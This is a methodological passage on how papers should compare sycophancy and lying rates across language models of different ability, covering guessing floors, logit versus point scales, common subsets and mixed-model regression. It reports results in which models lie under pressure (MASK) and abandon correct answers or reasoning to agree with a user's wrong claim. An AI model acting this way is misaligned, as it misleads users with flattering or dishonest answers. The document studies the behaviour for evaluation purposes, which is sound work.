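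Much of the increase in lying among the three Llama models comes from this floor. If the 70B model had lied in 49% of its clear cases, like the smallest model, its overall rate would still have been 34%. Even the 49% is weak evidence about honesty, because when a fact has only two possible answers, a model whose statement under pressure is unrelated to its earlier answer will contradict that answer half the time.

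Ren, Agarwal and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the analysis without the examples where a model had no belief. Larger models still lied more, but the correlation was weaker. It disappeared under a stricter measure, which counts a lie if any of ten attempts contains one. That measure is biased against erratic models, which are more likely to contradict themselves at least once in ten attempts.

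Excluding cases where a model has no belief doesn't make the comparison fully fair. A small model is then tested mainly on well-known facts, while a large one is also tested on obscure ones. Evasions also still count as not lying, even if a small model was evasive only because it couldn't write the text the prompt asked for.

MASK is more informative when the models being compared give clear answers equally often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 both gave clear answers in about three quarters of the examples, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Missing beliefs and evasion cannot explain a difference that large.

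## How should papers compare models of different ability?

A reader can compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 on MASK without adjustment, but most comparisons involve models further apart in ability. Suppose a user's objection lowers a weak model's accuracy on four-option questions from 40% to 30% and a strong model's from 95% to 88%. How the researcher expresses the loss determines which model looks more affected.

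| Measure of the loss | Weak model | Strong model | More affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 7 | Weak |
| Share of baseline accuracy | 25% | 7% | Weak |
| Share of accuracy above chance | 67% | 10% | Weak |
| Growth in errors | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | Strong |
| Logits | 0.44 | 0.95 | Strong |
| Logits after removing a 25% guessing floor | 1.25 | 0.98 | Weak |

Which model is more affected changes twice from the top of the table to the bottom. In the last row, accuracy is again 0.25 + 0.75*k*, where *k* is the share of answers that a model knows, so *k* falls from 20% to 6.7% for the weak model and from 93.3% to 84% for the strong one.

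More data would not settle the matter. Suppose the figures came from 1,000 questions, with independent samples of answers with and without pressure. The weak model's loss as a share of its accuracy would be larger by 18 points, give or take 9, but the strong model's loss in logits would be larger by 0.51, give or take 0.39. Two papers could therefore report opposite, statistically significant results from the same answers. After the correction for guessing, the weak model's loss is larger by 0.27 logits, with a margin of error of 0.75 because a score of 30% is so close to the assumed floor of 25%.

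Real results can reverse in the same way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) asked five models questions about images while a user asserted a wrong answer, either in the same prompt as the question or after the model had answered. It measured how often the model's written reasoning gave way. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the reasoning gave way more often when the user waited until the model had answered. The rate rose from 25.7% to 58.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 60.5% to 86.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 76.4% to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude looks the least sensitive to the change when the increases are measured in percentage points (33, 26 and 19), but the most sensitive when they are measured in logits (1.40, 1.45 and 1.94).

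### A guessing floor that may not exist

The correction for guessing may not work when a user insists on one wrong option, because the model then no longer picks at random. The weak model in the example knows 20% of the answers and guesses the other 80%, which gains it another 20 points by luck. Suppose it never abandons an answer it knows but adopts the user's wrong option on half of its guesses. It then loses 10 points and ends at 30%, as in the example. After the correction, it would appear to have lost two thirds of its knowledge, although it had lost none.

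Lucky guesses account for only 1.7 points of the strong model's accuracy, so at least 5.3 of the 7 points it lost must come from questions it had answered correctly without guessing. On this account, only the strong model lost such answers under pressure, although the four accuracies are the same as before.

Pressure toward a named wrong answer can also push a model below chance. If the weak model adopted the user's option on every guess, it would score 20%, and the formula would give a negative share of known answers, which has no logit. A model that always sides with the user scores 0%, so the floor under this kind of pressure is 0% rather than 25%.

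With four options, an objection that names no option can leave the floor at 25%. If the user objects to every answer, a model that only guesses, and always switches to another option at random, loses all its right answers (25% of the total). But a third of its wrong answers become right, which brings it back to 25%. If the user objects only to right answers, the same model falls to zero.

### Seven ways to compare

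In the table, *a*₀ is accuracy without pressure, *a*₁ is accuracy under pressure, *c* is chance level, and *L* is the lowest accuracy a model could reach. The baseline *a*₀ should come from a matched control because some answers change even without pressure.

| Method | Formula | Question it answers | Main assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | *a*₀ − *a*₁ | How many more answers per 100 go wrong? | The test resembles real use | Hides large changes in odds near 0% and 100% |
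| Share of attainable range | (*a*₀ − *a*₁)/(*a*₀ − *L*) | How much of what it could lose did the model lose? | The researcher knows *L* | Unstable when *a*₀ is close to *L* |
| Chance correction | *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), before and after | How much knowledge did the model stop using? | Models otherwise guess at random | Named wrong options, scores below *c* |
| Odds ratio | [*a*₀/(1 − *a*₀)] / [*a*₁/(1 − *a*₁)] | By what factor did the odds of a right answer fall? | Equal susceptibility means an equal factor | Scores of 0% or 100%, lucky guesses |
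| Common subset | Flips / questions that all models got right | Which model gives up more of the same right answers? | All models hold these answers equally firmly | Few questions remain, mostly easy ones |
| Equal difficulty | Flip rate on questions with the same baseline probability *p* for each model | Which model yields more when equally unsure? | Pressure works alike on different questions | Topics differ, and strong models have few such questions |
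| Item-level regression | Logit of a right answer = ability − difficulty + effect of pressure on the model | How far does pressure move each model on the same question? | The curve is right and difficulty is similar for all models | No flips at all, or difficulty that varies by model |

The first four methods need only the accuracies (and the floor, for two of them), so a reader can often apply them to a published paper. The share of attainable range depends heavily on the choice of floor. The weak model lost 25% of its range if the floor is zero, but 67% if the floor is chance level. The share is also unstable for very weak models. A model that falls from 28% to 27% loses a third of its accuracy above chance, but with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

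When pressure raises a score, the same calculation uses the distance from the baseline to the maximum score. On the pathology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 82% of that distance and Gemini 3 Flash's by 44%. This puts the two models in the same order as the change in logits does, and in the opposite order to the change in points.

The odds ratios in the example, 1.56 for the weak model and 2.59 for the strong one, are the exponentials of the logit changes. Neither measure distinguishes lucky guesses from other correct answers.

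### Scoring models on the questions they all got right

The other three methods use answers to individual questions. The easiest to explain is a common subset, which Islam and colleagues used to check their main results. Their five models had baseline accuracies between 46% and 67% on 462 questions, and the main results for each model covered only the questions it had answered correctly. The common subset was the 127 questions that all five models answered correctly. It included only one question about reading a clock, because Mistral Small 4 got just one of those right. The researchers dropped that question and rescored the models on the other 126.

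The table shows how often each model's reasoning yielded to the user's claim when that claim was included with the question. The second-column figures for GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are sums of published subtotals.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | All its own right answers | 126 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 46.3% | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.9% | 44.0% | 34.0% |
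| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.2 | 65.1% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8% | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The order of the models did not change, except that the second and third places swapped when the user spoke after the model's answer. Islam and colleagues conclude that the subset supports their comparison between models, which is a fair conclusion about the ranking.

The gaps between models did change. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost tied when each was scored on the questions it had answered correctly, but they were 10 points apart on the shared questions. The gap between Mistral and Grok grew from 24 points to 37. The shared questions were 59% of Mistral's right answers but 42% of Grok's, so restricting the test to them removed more of the harder questions from Grok's score. The original comparison made the stronger model look worse by including questions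 that the weaker one could not answer.

All the rates fell, by as much as 20.0 points in one setting and 22.5 in the other, because the shared questions are the easy ones. If each model's right answers had been spread independently over the questions, all five would have been right on about 32 questions instead of 127. A test of racial stereotypes supplied half of the 126, but only 29% to 37% of each model's own right answers. The models rarely gave way on that test (15.9% on average, compared with 63.6% for the pathology questions).

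Comparing models only on the questions they all answered correctly can bring back the ceiling effect that this method was supposed to remove. These questions tend to be easy, and on easy questions most models strongly prefer the right answer, so an objection seldom changes their answer. Gemini 3 Flash gave way 6.0% of the time, so a model that never gave way would be only 6 points better. Each additional model also shrinks the set of shared questions, which can't be larger than the number the weakest model got right.

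Two models can give the same right answer without being equally sure of it. Take the earlier pair of models that know 20% and 96% of the answers and guess the rest, and assume that the stronger one knows everything the weaker one does. On the questions both get right, about half of the weaker model's answers are lucky guesses, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of the stronger model's. If both models keep the answers they know and change half of their guesses when challenged, their flip rates on these questions are about 25% and 0.3%.

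Stricter screening can remove most lucky guesses. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still preferred the right text in six comparisons with letters or options swapped. A model that guessed the original answer and had an even chance of getting each comparison right would pass about once in 256 attempts.

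However, screening can leave too little to study. Chen and colleagues wanted to find the parts of each model that respond to pressure, so they also kept only the questions on which the model changed its answer. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, only 12 of 2,476 candidate questions remained for Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers did not report results for that condition. So few remained mainly because the model changed only 0.8% of the answers that passed the earlier screens. That rate is fairly precise because it is based on roughly 1,500 questions, but one can conclude almost nothing about changed answers from only 12 of them. If six of the 12 had some feature, the exact 95% interval for its frequency would run from 21% to 79%.

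A common subset can also make an effect larger. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of moving the instruction to reply with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question. For Qwen2.5-3B, the move raised the share of right answers it abandoned by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, and by 19.0 points on the 36 that Qwen3-4B had also answered correctly. The move must therefore have lowered the rate on the six excluded questions by about 14 points on average. On the 36 shared questions, the move lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points, and the difference between the two models was significant (p = 0.0059). Gupta and colleagues rely on that difference and do not treat the result for Qwen2.5-3B as confirmed on its own.

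Even when two models answer the same questions, they may not face the same pressure. In the free-form part of that study, another model wrote each objection after seeing the tested model's answer, so the two models were challenged with different arguments about the same question.

### Choosing questions of equal difficulty

Researchers can choose different questions for each model so that all models start equally unsure. The model that ends lower has then lost more, whatever scale is used to measure the loss. This method follows a basic principle of psychometrics, explained by Cooper and colleagues, that reliability is a property of the scores from a particular group, not of the test itself. A test that is too easy for one population can work very well for a less able one, so researchers have to check its reliability in each group they compare.

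The sets of items near the point of indecision may overlap little between models. In the SycoLens experiments, models mostly agreed on which moral stories drew more "wrong" verdicts, with a median correlation of 0.92 between two models' verdict rates. But whether a story was near one model's point of indecision was only weakly related to whether it was near another's (a median correlation of 0.25). Huang and Zhang conclude that an overall score weights the same stories differently for different models.

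Matching on uncertainty can reverse a ranking. Overall, the fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini more than Claude Sonnet 5 (38.1 points against 25.5). Near each model's own boundary, it moved Sonnet 5 more (91.7 points against 65.1). An overall effect is a weighted average,

overall effect = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × effect_b

where *n*_b is the number of stories at one level of uncertainty and *N* is the total. Sonnet 5 had so few stories near its boundary that its large effect there added little to its overall score. A reader who has the effect and the number of stories at each level can compare the models both ways. With just ten stories, the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 is wide, from 78.3 to 100 points, though it lies entirely above the estimate for GPT-5 mini.

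Existing tests often contain too few questions that a strong model is uncertain about, so researchers have to write harder ones. The new questions may differ in more than difficulty. If the strong model is tested on graduate physics and the weak model on general knowledge, a difference in flip rates could come from the subject. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two sets on topic and format, but some differences will remain.

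Measuring a question's difficulty also takes many answers. If a model gets a question right half the time, an estimate from ten answers has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Some questions will therefore look balanced by luck, and the model's next answers to them will tend to shift back toward its usual answer. To keep this shift from biasing the result, researchers should use one set of answers to choose the questions and a new set to measure the baseline.

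When models answer different questions, their plain average scores can't be compared directly. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about shortened benchmarks, where the average score depends on how hard the chosen questions are. The paper uses item response theory to separate ability from difficulty.

### Item-level regression

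A regression on individual answers can use every question, including those that only some models get right. A simple version is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ_m − b_i + *x* × δ_m

Here *P* is the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly, θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. The variable *x* is 1 under pressure and 0 in the control, so δ_m is the effect of pressure on that model in logits. A negative δ_m means that pressure lowers the chance of a correct answer. Papers can compare two models by the difference between their values of δ.

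With hundreds of questions, researchers usually treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which makes this a generalized linear mixed model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends mixed models for AI benchmarks and illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, mixed models need more assumptions than plain averages. But they can give narrower intervals, and researchers can check some of the assumptions against the data.

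The regression can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's example is a pair of reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical validity, the questions were more similar in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one. Pressure that lowers the logit equally on every question will lower accuracy more on the second task, because the models' chance of answering correctly is near 50% on more of its questions.

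For the same reason, regression and an odds ratio calculated from averages give different figures. Suppose question difficulty in the opening example has a standard deviation of 2 logits. On a typical question, the weak model then loses about 0.7 logits, compared with the 0.44 calculated from averages, and the strong model loses about 1.3, compared with 0.95.

Islam and colleagues used a regression of this type to predict whether the model gave way. They included effects for the model, the dataset, the kind of pressure and its timing, plus one for each question, since the same question appeared under five kinds of pressure. The pathology questions were the only set on which models gave way more often when the user's claim came later than when it came with the question. The odds of giving way when the claim came with the question were 0.42 times the odds when it came later (95% interval 0.35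 to 0.50).

The simple formula assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model, apart from overall ability. This may be wrong, since models' uncertain stories overlap only weakly. Researchers can add a separate term for each pairing of model and question, but estimating it requires repeated draws. Near the limits, the regression depends on assumptions as much as data. If a model never changes an answer, the estimated effect of pressure is minus infinity on a scale of giving way, unless the researcher adds a prior that pulls it toward ordinary values. On multiple-choice questions, the formula also needs a guessing parameter, though the same doubt remains about whether the floor exists.

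Regression doesn't remove the dependence on scale either. A difference in δ is measured in logits, and fitting a curve other than the logistic could make it smaller or larger.

### Starting from the claim

Researchers should choose between these methods based on the claim they want to make, preferably before they see the results. Most claims about behavior and ability concern harm in use, susceptibility or a trend with scale.

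The raw difference is the right measure of harm in use. In the opening example, pressure adds 100 wrong answers over 1,000 questions for the weak model and 70 for the strong one. A company choosing between the models would also want to know the totals under pressure, which are 700 and 120. The test questions still have to resemble the ones users ask, because a claim about use concerns the wider population of similar questions. Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on that population from accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

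A claim about susceptibility takes more steps:

1. Subtract a matched control, so that ordinary instability doesn't count as giving way.
2. Separate right-to-wrong changes from corrections.
3. Check that each model had room to move and that enough answers remain to show a difference that matters.
4. Compare the models at equal levels of certainty, or fit an item-level regression if the data allow it.
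5. Repeat the comparison in points and in logits, and on a common subset if it isn't too small.

If the order of the models stays the same throughout, the researcher can say that one model is more susceptible under the conditions tested. If the order changes with the scale, the researcher should name the scale when making the claim. The analysis of the opening example can't go past the third step, because the four accuracies don't show how sure the models were or which answers they changed.

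Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't affect which loss is larger. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5 7B the same 100 questions about common misconceptions in six languages and then objected in four ways. The model was right on 70% of the questions in English and 60% in Japanese. It abandoned 64.3% of its right answers in English but only 10.4% in Japanese, so the share of all answers that were right and stayed right after an objection was 25% in English and 54% in Japanese. English starts higher and ends lower, so its loss is larger on every scale that keeps scores in order. The study had no matched control, so part of the loss may be ordinary instability, but the difference in baseline accuracy can't explain the larger loss in English.

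When a model is near the floor, a finer score may reveal more than a correction would. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used a scale with several levels to score how far replies agreed with a user, and reports that models with low initial agreement often moved from a soft challenge to a neutral reply. A yes-or-no score for agreement would miss this change.

To study a trend with scale, researchers should use the same measure for every model and include enough models between the smallest and the largest to show the shape of the curve. They should fit the trend in both percentage points and logits and check whether it depends on models at the floor or ceiling. They should keep those models in the analysis, since an observed rate of 0 out of 100 still rules out a high true rate. They should be as careful about reporting no trend as about reporting one. In *From Preference Data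 to Personalization*, the correlation between changes in sycophancy and changes in accuracy on a difficult science test was only 0.13 across 12 models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.65, so a strong link remains possible.

For all three kinds of claim, "inconclusive" has to be an acceptable result, because no formula can correct a score that was too close to the floor or ceiling to change much.

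### What a paper should report

A reader can check most of these points if a paper gives the following:

- Baseline accuracy for each model, on the same questions and in the same format as the behavioral test.
- Chance level, with a note on whether the pressure or hint could push a model below it.
- The attainable range of each score. This could be 1 − accuracy for a bias score on ambiguous questions, or the lowest and highest possible agreement between two runs.
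- The result of a matched control, given separately and not only subtracted.
- Counts behind every rate, including how many answers were right, how many changed in each direction and how many the researchers excluded.
- Results on two scales, normally percentage points and odds ratios or logits, with intervals for both.

When papers publish counts, readers can make some of the comparisons themselves. Pokharel and Agrawal sort answers into right and kept, right and changed, wrong and kept, and wrong and changed. On the misconception questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 64.6% of its answers and GPT-5.4 mini changed 31.2%. Readers can calculate from the published shares that 9 to 12 points of that 33-point gap come from Llama having more wrong answers to change, depending on which model's mix of right and wrong answers is used as the standard.

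Reporting results on two scales takes little extra work once the data exist. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives both odds ratios and differences in percentage points when it compares the same models under different forms of access. Its odds ratios are averages over the whole set of prompts, so they measure something different from a regression coefficient for a single prompt. A paper should state which kind of odds ratio it reports.

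The advice from two recent studies of sycophancy tests only partly overlaps with this list. Huang and Zhang ask for the type of pressure, the answer format, a matched control and a breakdown by the model's uncertainty. Where a right answer exists, they also ask for the direction of the changes. Their breakdown by uncertainty is more informative than baseline accuracy and works for moral questions that have no right answer, but it requires more data, since it took 21 verdicts per story.

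Under the checklist from Gupta and colleagues, researchers should check whether only one of the conditions names an answer, check where each formatting instruction sits, and report the two directions of change separately. Only the last item concerns how to calculate the score, while the first two catch design mistakes that no later calculation can repair. In SycEval, for example, results on two scales would not have shown that preemptive objections named an answer while later ones did not.

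Neither paper recommends reporting the attainable range or a second scale, although both discuss scores near a limit. These details matter most when models differ widely in ability. Huang and Zhang compared recent commercial models, and Gupta and colleagues compared three small ones, so their main concern was the wording of the test.

### Should raw scores stand?

A reasonable objection is that every correction adds an assumption, and a researcher with seven methods can pick the one that gives the preferred answer. A raw score is at least easy to understand, and every reader can see how the researcher obtained it.

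The objection is right about harm in use, and every paper should report raw scores because other measures are calculated from them. But comparing susceptibility by raw differences also requires assumptions. It treats a point lost at 95% as equal to a point lost at 40%, and the result depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions. On the pathology questions, comparing unadjusted scores would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 look the least sensitive to the timing of a user's claim, mainly because its rate was already 76.4% and could rise by only about 24 points.

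The worry that researchers will pick a convenient method is harder to answer. Choosing the main measure in advance helps, as does publishing the individual answers so that others can try a different measure. Researchers who choose later can at least disclose it. Huang and Zhang state that they selected their nine main tests after a first analysis of the data, and that their correction for multiple tests does not cover that selection. Reporting results on two scales also limits researchers' freedom to choose, because readers can see when a result holds on only one.
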